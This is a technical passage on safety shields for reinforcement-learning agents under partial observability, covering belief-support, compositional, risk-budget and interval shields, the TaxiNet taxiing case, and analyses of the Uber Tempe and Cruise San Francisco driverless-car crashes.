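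To test whether information alone would be enough, the researchers gave some agents the current belief support as an extra input without blocking any actions. These agents learned faster than agents with only the raw observations, but the improvement was smaller than with a shield, and they still behaved unsafely. The support shows where an agent may be, but the agent still has to learn from experience which actions are dangerous there. In another test, in Obstacle, an unshielded agent received the observation, the support and the list of actions that a shield would have allowed. A shielded agent with only the raw observation did much better.

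The shield and the state estimate work well together. In Obstacle, REINFORCE learned quickly with both, but with only the shield it needed about 2,000 episodes to make progress, because it had to infer its position from its observations. Hidden information seems to be the main difficulty in these environments, since REINFORCE soon found the best strategy in all six, even without a shield, when the researchers made the state fully visible.

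In Evade, however, shielded and unshielded agents earned similar rewards, because the shield often blocked nothing or blocked moves that had only a tiny chance of ending in a collision. An agent moving at random reached the door in 8% of episodes with the shield and about 1% without it, but 8% is still too low for fast learning. DQN and a variant of it struggled to find the best strategy even with a shield.

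### Larger worlds

A shield for the whole model soon becomes impractical to compute. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* describes a way to build it from smaller ones. In Obstacle, for example, the researchers cut the grid into four quadrants. The model of each quadrant also includes, as end points, the cells just outside it that the agent could reach in one move. A solver computes a local shield for each quadrant, and the agent may take an action only if all the local shields allow it.

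For an Obstacle grid with 101 states, this reduced the computing time from 598 to 55 seconds. It also produced a shield for an Intercept model with 49,235 states in 4,601 seconds, whereas the central method had not finished after $10^5$ seconds. That Intercept model is about five times as large as the largest model that the central method solved, which had 10,368 states. This is a smaller improvement in model size than the two orders of magnitude that the paper claims. One larger Evade model also worked in parts, but the paper gives no state count for it.

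Agents with local shields never broke the safety requirement. They reached the goal in 75% of training episodes, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield and 25% for agents with none. After training, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded 95% of the time and unshielded agents 40%. The newer paper covers four environments instead of six, but its violation counts for unshielded agents are identical to those from 2023, so they are probably not a new measurement.

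The paper's safety theorem guarantees that no sequence of allowed actions leads to a bad state, but not that there will always be an allowed action. Suppose we split the road of the steering vehicle that cannot stop into left and right parts. The local shield for the left part allows steering right, and the one for the right part allows steering left. A vehicle that knows it is on the left is therefore allowed to set off. After one turn with the 0.1% sensor, it could be on either side, and the two shields allow no action in common. The central algorithm would have found before the start that this vehicle has no safe strategy.

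Sheng and colleagues had earlier avoided some of these dead ends by building shields room by room, starting with the room that contains the goal and working backwards. A doorway counts as a goal for one room only if the winning region of the next room includes it. Looking only a few steps ahead also saves time. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) recomputes a winning region for a fixed number of future steps as the agent moves, using statistical predictions of where other moving agents will be.

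### Is the shield too cautious?

In Refuel, ruling out every risk, however small, can slow the rover down. The rover's movements are uncertain, and it needs them to turn out well to reach its goal. The shield sends it back to recharge whenever it might otherwise run out of energy, so it may need several attempts. If episodes are very short, the shielded rover never arrives, while an unshielded one often gets there in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery. The difference disappears in longer episodes.

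Carr and colleagues reply that even an overcautious shield is useful at the start of training, and that it can be removed later if some violations are tolerable. When they switched it off after 1,000 episodes, the agent broke the safety requirement in nearly half of the remaining ones, because it had never had to learn which actions to avoid. When they instead applied the shield with a probability that fell slowly from one to zero, the agent occasionally incurred the penalties while it still had some protection, and after training it failed in about one episode in a thousand.

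That works well for a robot that can bump into things without serious harm, but it doesn't help where a single failure is unacceptable, because the guarantee ends as soon as the shield allows an unsafe action.

A shield can instead stay on but allow a fixed amount of risk. Earlier shields of this kind judged each action separately, so several actions with a small risk could together exceed the limit. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that in general no shield can guarantee the limit without interfering with some agents that already meet it. Suppose chance takes a drone to place A or place B with equal probability. In each place it can choose a safe action or one that certainly crashes it, and the overall limit on crashes is 50%. A drone that takes the fatal action in only one of the two places stays within the limit, but a drone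 that takes it in whichever place it reaches always crashes. When the drone is at A, the shield cannot observe what it would have done at B. A shield that allows the fatal action in both places therefore lets some drones exceed the limit, while one that blocks it in either place interferes with a drone that was within the limit.

The conflict disappears if the limit is zero, at least when the state is fully visible. A shield can then guarantee every agent's safety without ever interfering with an agent that is already safe.

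Heck and colleagues therefore settle for a shield that can't allow any more choices without exceeding the risk limit. Their program goes through choices that an agent has made and allows each one only if the worst combination of allowed choices still stays within the limit. In a drone delivery task with about 87,000 states and a limit of 20%, an agent that ignored safety crashed 91% of the time without a shield. A shield that guarantees safety let through 16% of this agent's choices, while the new shield let through 74% and kept the risk at 20%. With a limit of 1%, the new shield was no more permissive than the one that guarantees safety. For an agent trained to be careful, the shield that guarantees safety already let through 98.7% of choices, so its apparent overcaution depends largely on how reckless the agent is.

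Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get around the problem by making the agent declare its plans. The agent carries a risk budget $q$, which starts at the overall limit. Whenever it takes an action $a$ in state $s$, it must assign a new budget $q'(s')$ to every state that might follow, so that on average the budget does not grow:

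$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q'(s') \;\leq\; q.$$

No new budget may be lower than the unavoidable risk from that state. (If the agent chooses its action at random, the inequality must hold on average over its choices.) The drone could assign 100% to A and nothing to B, or the reverse, but not 100% to both. The shield at A then only has to check the budget. The researchers prove that the total risk stays within the limit both during and after training, and that the agent can still come as close as desired to the best reward any safe strategy earns.

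Applying these budgets requires knowing the transition probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that this requirement is "seldom met in practice". Their method estimates a range for each probability from samples and applies the budget to the worst values in those ranges. The guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, and the shield becomes less restrictive as more data narrow the ranges.

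A shield that guarantees safety with certainty can't be learned from data in a comparable way, because building it requires knowing which probabilities are zero, and no number of samples can prove that. For example, a robot with a 0.1% chance of slipping on each move would still make 3,000 moves without slipping about 5% of the time.

Apart from their data requirements, the main limitation of these three risk-limited shields is that they assume a fully visible state. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) extends the idea to agents with unreliable perception, such as those guided by a camera. Perception errors can leave a support-based shield with no action to allow. The paper's shield permits an action only if, under every belief consistent with the agent's history, the action is safe with at least a chosen probability.

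## A taxiing aircraft guided by a camera: when no action is certainly safe

The shields in the grid worlds need a list of the readings that each state can produce. Nobody can write such a list for a camera, because the same stretch of taxiway looks different at noon, at dusk and in the rain, and a neural network may misjudge any of the pictures. Several research groups have studied this problem with TaxiNet, an experimental neural network from Boeing that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a taxiway. From each picture, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading angle, and a controller steers by these estimates.

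### From pictures to a POMDP

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) reduces this system to a small model. The aircraft fails if it gets more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. Within these limits, the model has five sideways positions $c$, from far left (−2) to far right (2), and three headings $h$: left (−1), straight (0) and right (1). This gives 15 states, and failure is the sixteenth.

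At each step the aircraft rolls forward and steers left, straight or right ($a = -1, 0, 1$). The paper lists the result for every combination, and the whole list amounts to two equations:

$$h' = h + a, \qquad c' = c + h'.$$

The aircraft fails if $h'$ is outside the range −1 to 1 or $c'$ is outside the range −2 to 2. For example, an aircraft that is heading left and steers left again has turned too far.

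To model the camera and the network, the researchers ran TaxiNet on 11,108 pictures for which they knew the true position and heading. These are the counts for the heading:

| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

TaxiNet got the heading right in 70% of the pictures and the position in 62%. When it reported "left", the aircraft was heading straight in 49% of cases. Dividing each count by its row total gives the observation probabilities. When the aircraft is heading left, TaxiNet reports "straight" with probability 91/2,101, or 4.3%. The model needs no other information about the camera or the network.

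Păsăreanu and colleagues used their model to check a fixed controller. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* lets the agent choose its actions, which turns the model into a POMDP.

### Why the winning region is empty

An aircraft with exact readings of its heading would always be safe, because it could straighten out in one step by choosing $a = -h$ and then hold its course forever. With TaxiNet's readings, however, the researchers found that none of the supports the aircraft can reach is winning.

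The steering equations explain why. Suppose that two headings are possible, $h_1$ and a larger one $h_2$. Every steering command changes both by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same, and the two possible positions drift apart:

$$c_2' - c_1' = (c_2 - c_1) + (h_2 - h_1).$$

On the taxiway, $c_2 - c_1$ is between −4 and 4, and it grows by at least 1 per step, so at least one of the two possibilities ends in failure within nine steps, whatever the aircraft does. The camera readings may not show which possibility is real before then. In the data, TaxiNet read each position as "centre" and each heading as "straight" at least some of the time, so nine readings of "centre, straight" in a row would not rule out either possibility.

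An aircraft that starts without knowing its heading therefore has no certainly safe strategy. It could learn its heading for certain only from a reading that some states can never produce. The only evidence that such readings exist is a zero count in the data, such as the 0 of 2,101 in the table.

An aircraft that does know its heading could ignore the camera and go straight, but only because steering never goes wrong in this model. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which 10% of steering commands have the wrong effect, for example because of wind. Three left turns in a row are fatal from any state, and in this version there is always a chance of them, so the aircraft eventually fails with probability one, even with perfect vision.

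### Bounds on the belief

Unlike a support-based shield, the interval shield takes the probabilities into account, but it allows for errors in the measured rates. It works as follows:

1. Before the aircraft moves, a program calculates a confidence interval for the probability of each reading in each state. The 91 misreadings in 2,101 pictures, for instance, give a 95% interval of about 3.5% to 5.3%.
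2. While the aircraft taxis, the shield keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state. After every action and reading, it updates these bounds with Bayes' rule, using the least and most favourable rates in the intervals.
3. For each action, it calculates the lowest probability that the action is safe, under any belief within the bounds. An action counts as safe in a state if an aircraft with perfect vision could take it there.
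4. It allows the action if this lowest probability is at least a chosen threshold $\beta$.

The exact set of beliefs that fit the history soon becomes too complicated to compute, because the number of its corners can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The shield therefore uses the separate bounds for each state, which enclose this set in a box. It computes the bounds by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing or minimizing a quantity under linear constraints. Because the box contains every belief in the exact set, the shield may block more actions than necessary, but it never allows one that it would block if it used the exact set.

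The paper gives an example with two states that never change. The belief in state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The sensor then gives a reading that has a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1, and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. The new belief in state 1 is lowest if the old belief was 0.4, the reading had its lowest probability in state 1, and it had its highest probability in state 2:

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.28}{0.52} = \frac{7}{13} \approx 0.538.$$

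The opposite choices give the upper bound, 27/31, or about 0.871. Suppose an action is safe only in state 1. The shield allows it if $\beta$ is 0.5 and blocks it if $\beta$ is 0.6. The midpoints of all these ranges give an ordinary belief of 0.727, so a shield that relied on it would allow the action in both cases. A support-based shield would block it in both cases because state 2 remains possible.

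The method also relaxes one of the Markov assumptions by allowing the error rates to change from one step to the next, as long as they stay within their intervals.

### A guarantee with two probabilities

The guarantee for the interval shield has to cover two kinds of bad luck. The test pictures may have been unrepresentative, so that some true error rate lies outside its interval. And even if all the intervals are right, an allowed action may turn out to be unsafe. Let $\lambda$ be the confidence that all the intervals are right at once, and let $\gamma$ be the lowest probability with which an action that counts as safe really keeps the aircraft within its limits. The theorem states that

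$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\big[\Pr(\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}) \geq (\beta\gamma)^H\big] \geq \lambda.$$

The inner bound comes from multiplying the probabilities of staying safe at each step. If the aircraft has been safe so far, the next action is safe in its true state with probability at least $\beta$, and such an action then keeps the aircraft safe with probability at least $\gamma$. The theorem applies only while the shield leaves at least one action available.

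The confidence $\lambda$ comes from adding up the chances that each interval is wrong. With 15 states and 15 possible readings, there are 225 intervals. For 95% confidence in all of them, each can have only about a 0.02% chance of being wrong, which makes the intervals wider.

In the TaxiNet model, $\gamma$ is 1, because steering never goes wrong. The guaranteed safety then depends only on the threshold and the number of steps:

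| Threshold $\beta$ | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.6% | Practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.99999 | 99.98% | 99.9% | 99% |

Even a threshold that sounds strict, such as $\beta = 0.95$, thus guarantees only a 36% probability of safety over 20 steps. The actual probability can be much higher, since the theorem assumes that every action is as risky as the shield allows. In simulations with this threshold, the aircraft avoided failure in 66% of runs.

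### How the shields performed

In these simulations, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning proposed the actions. If the shield blocked a proposal, the program picked one of the allowed actions at random. If the shield allowed no action, the run ended and counted as "stuck". In the random condition, each run used error rates drawn from the confidence intervals. In the adversarial condition, an optimiser searched the intervals for a fixed set of rates that made the aircraft fail often. Each condition had 200 runs of 20 steps.

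The researchers tried nine thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95, for each shield that uses one. These are the results in the random condition at each shield's lowest-failure setting:

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval ($\beta = 0.90$) | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Single belief ($\beta = 0.95$) | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Latest reading only ($\beta = 0.95$) | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
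| Support-based | 9% | 91% | 0% |

The single-belief shield uses Bayes' rule with the measured error rates as if they were exact. In the adversarial condition, it failed in 37.5% of runs and got stuck in 14%, while the interval shield failed in 27% and got stuck in 34.5%.

The interval shield's advantage is less certain than it looks in the table. Picking the best of nine settings after the fact favours lucky results, and each failure rate has a margin of error of about six or seven percentage points. When both shields used a threshold of 0.95, the interval shield failed in 34% of the random runs, almost as often as the single-belief shield, and got stuck more often. In a further adversarial test with intervals of different widths, the lowest failure rates were 27% for the interval shield and 29.5% for the single-belief shield. The single-belief shield completed 70% of its runs at that setting,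 compared with 53.5% for the interval shield.

The experiments also didn't test a controller without a shield, so they don't show how much any of the shields improved safety. A failure rate of one in four within 20 steps would be unacceptable for a real aircraft.

How bad it is to get stuck depends on what happens next. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that the aircraft could take another picture, stop or alert a human operator. If stopping is always safe, an aircraft with the support-based shield is much like the vehicle that parks for good. It rarely fails, but it never completes its run.

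### A shield that uses sets of estimates

Scarbro and colleagues had earlier built a shield based on conformal prediction, in which the network outputs a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. They used test pictures to make the sets large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 99.5%. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. It does not use the history, so earlier pictures cannot help it interpret an ambiguous one.

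To compare this shield with the others, *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* used data from a simulated robot that drives along a taxiway with a camera. In the random condition, with the settings that produced the fewest failures, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while the interval shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. With the settings that produced the most completed runs, the conformal shield completed 25%, the interval shield 22% and the single-belief shield 38%. The figures for the interval and single-belief shields are less precise than the paper states, because their published margins of error correspond to 100 runs instead of 200.

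The two methods also depend on different assumptions. The conformal guarantee applies to new pictures from the same mix of situations as the test pictures. A shield changes where the aircraft goes, which may change this mix. The interval method measures the error rates separately for each state, so its guarantee doesn't depend on how often the aircraft visits each one. Neither guarantee covers a change in the pictures that a given state produces.

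### Where the ranking changes

The same paper also reports tests of the shields on three other problems. CartPole is a standard control task in which a cart must keep a pole balanced. Obstacle and Refuel are modified versions of the grid worlds that Carr and colleagues used. The table shows the percentage of runs that failed and the percentage that got stuck, again in the random condition and at the lowest-failure settings.

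| Problem | States | Possible readings | Interval | Single belief | Support-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 82 | 82 | Too slow | 1.5% failed, 0% stuck | 1.5% failed, 0% stuck |
| Obstacle | 50 | 3 | 5.5% failed, 80.5% stuck | 16% failed, 52.5% stuck | 1% failed, 99% stuck |
| Refuel | 344 | 29 | Too slow | 0% failed, 84% stuck | Too many supports |

In CartPole, a single reading almost identifies the state, so the simple shields work as well as the elaborate ones. In Obstacle, each reading fits many cells that require different actions. The interval shield prevented more failures there than the single-belief shield, but mostly by blocking every action.

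In Refuel, the shield that uses only the latest reading completed the most runs. With a threshold of 0.5, it completed 97% and failed in 3%, while the single-belief shield completed at most 62%. The researchers had hidden the fuel warning and the crash signal from the agent, and a shield that tracked the resulting uncertainty often had no action it could allow.

The interval shield is also slow. On TaxiNet it took 83 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 9 microseconds for the single-belief shield. This is fast enough for a slow aircraft modeled with 16 states, but the time grows quickly in larger models.

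### Darkness and shadows

All these error rates come from a fixed collection of pictures. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the pictures are independent samples and that the conditions producing them stay the same over time. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of lighting by dividing Boeing's pictures into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet got the heading right in 91% of the bright pictures but only 54% of the dark ones. In dark pictures taken when the aircraft was centred and heading straight, it classified the aircraft as heading left more often (621 pictures) than correctly (499).

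They then calculated the risk of failure over 40 steps for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and heading straight. In the worst case, the risk was 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark. A model based on all the pictures together gave 31%, which is about ten times too high for bright light and far too low for the dark.

Confidence intervals do not solve this problem, because they account only for sampling error. An interval of 3.5% to 5.3%, calculated from a mixture of daylight and dusk pictures, may not contain the rate for either condition. Watson and colleagues build a separate model for each kind of light and calculate a bound that holds in whatever order the conditions occur. This restores the Markov assumptions for changes that the modeller anticipated.

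Some changes are harder to foresee. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested an early version of TaxiNet in about 4,000 half-minute runs in a flight simulator. The aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of them. In the early morning the system consistently failed to follow the line, and at an intersection with another runway it steered off the runway. On clear afternoons its performance fluctuated because the aircraft's own shadow disrupted the network. The fluctuations disappeared when the researchers switched off the simulation of shadows. After retraining on more varied pictures, the best version left the runway in 0.6% of runs, though it still had trouble at the intersection.

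A shadow stays in view from one picture to the next, so the errors it causes are not independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a safety check to TaxiNet that examines the network's internal signals for signs of an error and rejects 17.9% of pictures. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. If the pictures were independent, it would give up about three times in 100 million attempts. But if a shadow caused the first rejection, the next nine pictures will probably show the same shadow.

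### What test pictures cannot prove

Even independent pictures cannot prove that an error is impossible, just as a robot's safe moves cannot prove that it never slips, but they do limit how common the error can be. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ pictures is $(1-p)^n$. The upper end of a two-sided 95% confidence interval is the rate at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

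$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}.$$

For 1,000 pictures without an error, this gives a bound of 0.37%. For the 2,101 pictures in which TaxiNet never mistook "left" for "right", it gives 0.18%, or about one error in 570 pictures. A million pictures without an error would lower the bound to about four in a million. No finite number of pictures can lower it to exactly zero, which a support-based shield requires.

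It is easy to mistake rare errors for impossible ones. In Păsăreanu and colleagues' data, TaxiNet confused positions on the left of the centreline with positions on the right in eight pictures, though they write that it does not make this error. When they calculated confidence intervals for the whole system, they left out every error they had not observed.

Test data alone therefore cannot establish that a system with learned perception is safe with probability one. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that formal proofs could show that a network never makes certain errors. Such a proof needs a precise description of every picture the camera might take from a given position. Watson and colleagues note that realistic sensors are hard to model, and that methods for verifying neural networks can handle only networks of modest size.

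Another approach is to make safety depend less on the network. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a taxiing system with separate monitors based on GPS, inertial sensors and a second computer vision method. If the monitors detect a problem, a simple program with a proof of correctness can slow or stop the aircraft. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* reports a demonstration showing that the system can stay safe even when the network has defects. Only the simple program then needs a proof, but the safety argument still requires that the monitors detect the danger in time and that stopping is safe, which it may not be on a runway where another aircraft is about to land.

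### Limiting the risk instead

If certainty is impossible, limiting the risk is a more useful goal. Almost-sure safety cannot help an engineer choose between two cameras that are both sometimes wrong, even if one errs far less often. Scarbro and colleagues add that many systems, including the taxiing aircraft, would eventually fail with probability one if they ran forever, so they ask how likely the aircraft is to fail within a fixed number of steps.

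Aviation already works with numerical limits. Regulators in the United States and Europe require failures that would destroy a large aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance interprets as about one in a billion ($10^{-9}$) per flight hour. They accept higher rates for less serious failures, which would usually include rolling slowly off a taxiway but would not include a collision on a runway.

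The interval shield's guarantee falls far short of the strictest limit. If the aircraft makes one decision per second, a risk of $10^{-9}$ per hour allows a risk of only about $3 \times 10^{-13}$ per decision. Showing that a single reading meets this limit would require testing more than ten trillion pictures without an error. Combining several pictures would greatly reduce this number, but only if their errors were independent.

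Any constant risk adds up over long use, even one this small. If a type of failure occurs at a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly for 100,000 hours would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. An aircraft has many systems that could fail in this way, so the total risk is higher. But regulators can choose the limit with the fleet's lifetime in mind.

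It is harder to show that a system meets the limit. Testing alone would take about 3.7 billion flight hours without a failure, so engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent systems each fail with probability $10^{-5}$ in a given hour, and only a failure of both is fatal, the risk of a fatal failure in that hour is $10^{-10}$. This calculation does not hold for two cameras that feed the same neural network, because one shadow can make both fail at once.

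## Two driverless-car crashes: when the model leaves something out

A safety proof for a POMDP covers only the states and events in the model. Driverless cars have crashed in situations that their software did not properly represent, and investigators have reconstructed two such crashes, one involving an Uber car and the other a Cruise car, to within fractions of a second. Neither company had verified its car as a POMDP, and the investigators did not use the term. But their findings are detailed enough to infer which assumption of a POMDP guarantee would have failed in each case.

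### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software was travelling at about 45 mph in Tempe, Arizona. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the labels the software gave her and the paths it predicted for her.

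| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
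| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman early and kept tracking her until the crash. But whenever her label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It needed her position at two different times to calculate her speed and direction, so after most label changes it treated her as stationary even though she was walking.

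The predictions were also wrong when a label lasted long enough for a history to build up. The software predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and test operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

A correct prediction would have left enough time to stop. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and could increase it by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within these limits, a car at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, ignoring any delay in the brakes. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before the impact, but only about 22 metres away when the software detected the danger. The software then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of concerns about false alarms. By then it could no longer avoid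 the collision within its braking limits, so it only sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

In terms of a POMDP, the software's predictions relied on a state that omitted relevant history. After a change of label, the state $x_t$ of the tracked object consisted of little more than its label and its present position. The Markov assumption requires that

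$$\Pr(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, x_{t-1}, x_{t-2}, \dots) = \Pr(x_{t+1} \mid x_t).$$

This is false for a person crossing a road. If she was a metre further west a second ago, she will probably be a metre further east a second from now.

The software also assumed that unknown objects never move, so it treated possible events as impossible. This error is more serious for a guarantee of certain safety, which stays valid if the model's probabilities are wrong but not if transitions are missing. A cautious modeller would have let unknown objects move in any direction at walking pace. Then, 5.2 seconds before the impact, the woman's possible future positions would have included the car's lane, which she did reach on foot, and a shield would have slowed the car. It would also have slowed the car for every unidentified object near the road.

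### San Francisco, October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into its dealings with regulators and one by the engineering firm Exponent into the technical causes.

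The Cruise car hit the woman at 18.6 mph, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, and its left front wheel ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, but 0.05 seconds later it began to pull over with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph and stopped again 8.8 seconds after the impact.

The investigation leaves some doubt about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. She landed in its lane 21.5 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Exponent calculated that a brake command at that moment would have narrowly prevented contact, but the software did not send one until 0.25 seconds before the impact. Exponent also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation, because the Nissan hit her more than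 two seconds before the last moment when braking could have prevented contact.

The cause of the dragging is clearer. After a collision, Cruise's software chose its response partly by where the car had been hit, which it inferred from the object's last tracked position. The woman was so close to the front of the car that its lidar, which measures distances with laser light, could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car, and the car pulled over, as it was programmed to do after a side impact. If the software had identified a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

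A second error contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the rule for pulling over should have let it stay, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. With a correct map, the car should have stayed where it was despite misjudging the impact.

Exponent found that the collision software treated every object that was not a motor vehicle or similarly large as a vulnerable person, including objects it could not identify, so the label was not the problem at this stage, unlike in Tempe. The software had the woman's position wrong and acted on this single estimate as if it were certain.

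A support-based shield would have accounted for both possible positions of the person. Pulling over may be harmless if she is beside the car, but it drags her if she is underneath. Staying put avoids dragging her in either case, so the shield would have blocked the car from moving until it could rule out that she was underneath.

This works only if the model allows a person in front of the car to produce the reading "object at the side". A modeller who had not thought of the raised leg might have given that reading a probability of zero. The shield would then have removed the true situation from the support and allowed the car to pull over. Such a model breaks the assumption that it includes every reading a situation can produce.

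Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the problem could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. The company estimated that a collision of this kind that risked serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles. At the estimated rates, they had a 61% to 95% chance of driving that far without such a collision, so a clean record could not have ruled the problem out.

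The software also made poor use of what it had recorded. It had tracked the woman for more than 35 seconds, and a camera had filmed the Nissan hitting her, but her track then became intermittent and disappeared. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, describes the car's behaviour as consistent with "forgetting" that a pedestrian was nearby. A correct update of the support avoids this because it removes a position only if the latest reading could not have occurred with the person there. Readings from a sensor that does not cover the area under the car cannot rule out that she is there.

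Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed approval from a remote operator before moving again. Remote staff were connected to its video and audio within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Like the steering vehicle that can stop and take another reading, the car had a way to reduce its uncertainty, but it waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again.

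### The cost of assuming independent errors

More lidar readings would probably not have helped the Cruise car while it stood still, because its body blocked the sensors' view. Waiting for more readings helps only if the new ones can correct errors in the old ones.

The steering vehicle that waits for a lead of three readings has a risk of about $10^{-9}$ per move if each reading has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong.

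Suppose instead that the vehicle's sensor has a 0.1% chance of a wiring fault that inverts every reading. An engineer who tests many such sensors once each would still find an error rate of 0.1%. But the first three readings now always agree, and all three are wrong with probability 0.001. The risk on the first move is therefore $10^{-3}$, a million times the calculated figure, and taking 300 readings instead of three would not reduce it.

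In a fleet of a million such vehicles, the engineer would put the chance of losing even one vehicle on the first move at one in a thousand, but about 1,000 would leave the road. The fault adds no risk to later moves, unlike glare, which can return at any stop.

Even a rare shared fault soon dominates. If a fraction $q$ of sensors is inverted and all sensors also make independent errors 0.1% of the time, the risk on the first move with a required lead of $d$ is approximately

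$$q + \frac{1}{999^d}.$$

Suppose one sensor in 100,000 is inverted. Raising the lead from two to three appears to lower the risk from one in a million to one in a billion. But the true risk falls only from 1.1 to 1.0 in 100,000, and waiting longer can't lower it much further.

Repeated readings can distinguish these two kinds of sensor, which an average error rate cannot. If an engineer takes two readings from each of 3,000 sensors, the expected number of sensors with both readings wrong is 0.003 if each reading has an independent 0.001 chance of error, and three if each sensor has a 0.001 chance of being permanently inverted. The test has to repeat the conditions that cause the shared error, because two readings in clear weather would not reveal errors caused by glare.

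Sensors of a different kind can also help. In San Francisco, the software still had not detected that the woman was under the car as it dragged her. The car stopped because its wheel-speed sensors registered that one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

### Enlarging the state

There is a standard reply to the objection that the real world is not Markov: the modeller can add the missing history to the state. If the next state depends on the last $k$ states, the new state is the list

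$$\tilde{s}_t = (s_{t-k+1}, \dots, s_t).$$

This list contains everything that affects what happens next, so the Markov assumption holds again. The same method works for any memory with finitely many possible values, such as whether a sensor is inverted.

The reply is correct, and Uber applied the same idea in one of its repairs after the Tempe crash, when it changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions after the label changed. Uber also added crossing the road outside a crosswalk to the possible goals for pedestrians. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new software identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact, at a distance of 88 metres, and began braking in time to avoid her. The simulation does not show how much keeping the earlier positions helped, because Uber had changed several things at once.

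Enlarging the state can make a proof much harder to compute. A model with 20 states has about a million belief supports. If the state has to record the previous state as well, there can be 400 states and about $2.6 \times 10^{120}$ supports. Even a single hidden yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states to 40 and raises the number of supports to about a trillion. In general, adding such a fact to a model with $n$ states changes the number of supports from

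$$2^n - 1 \quad\text{to}\quad 2^{2n} - 1.$$

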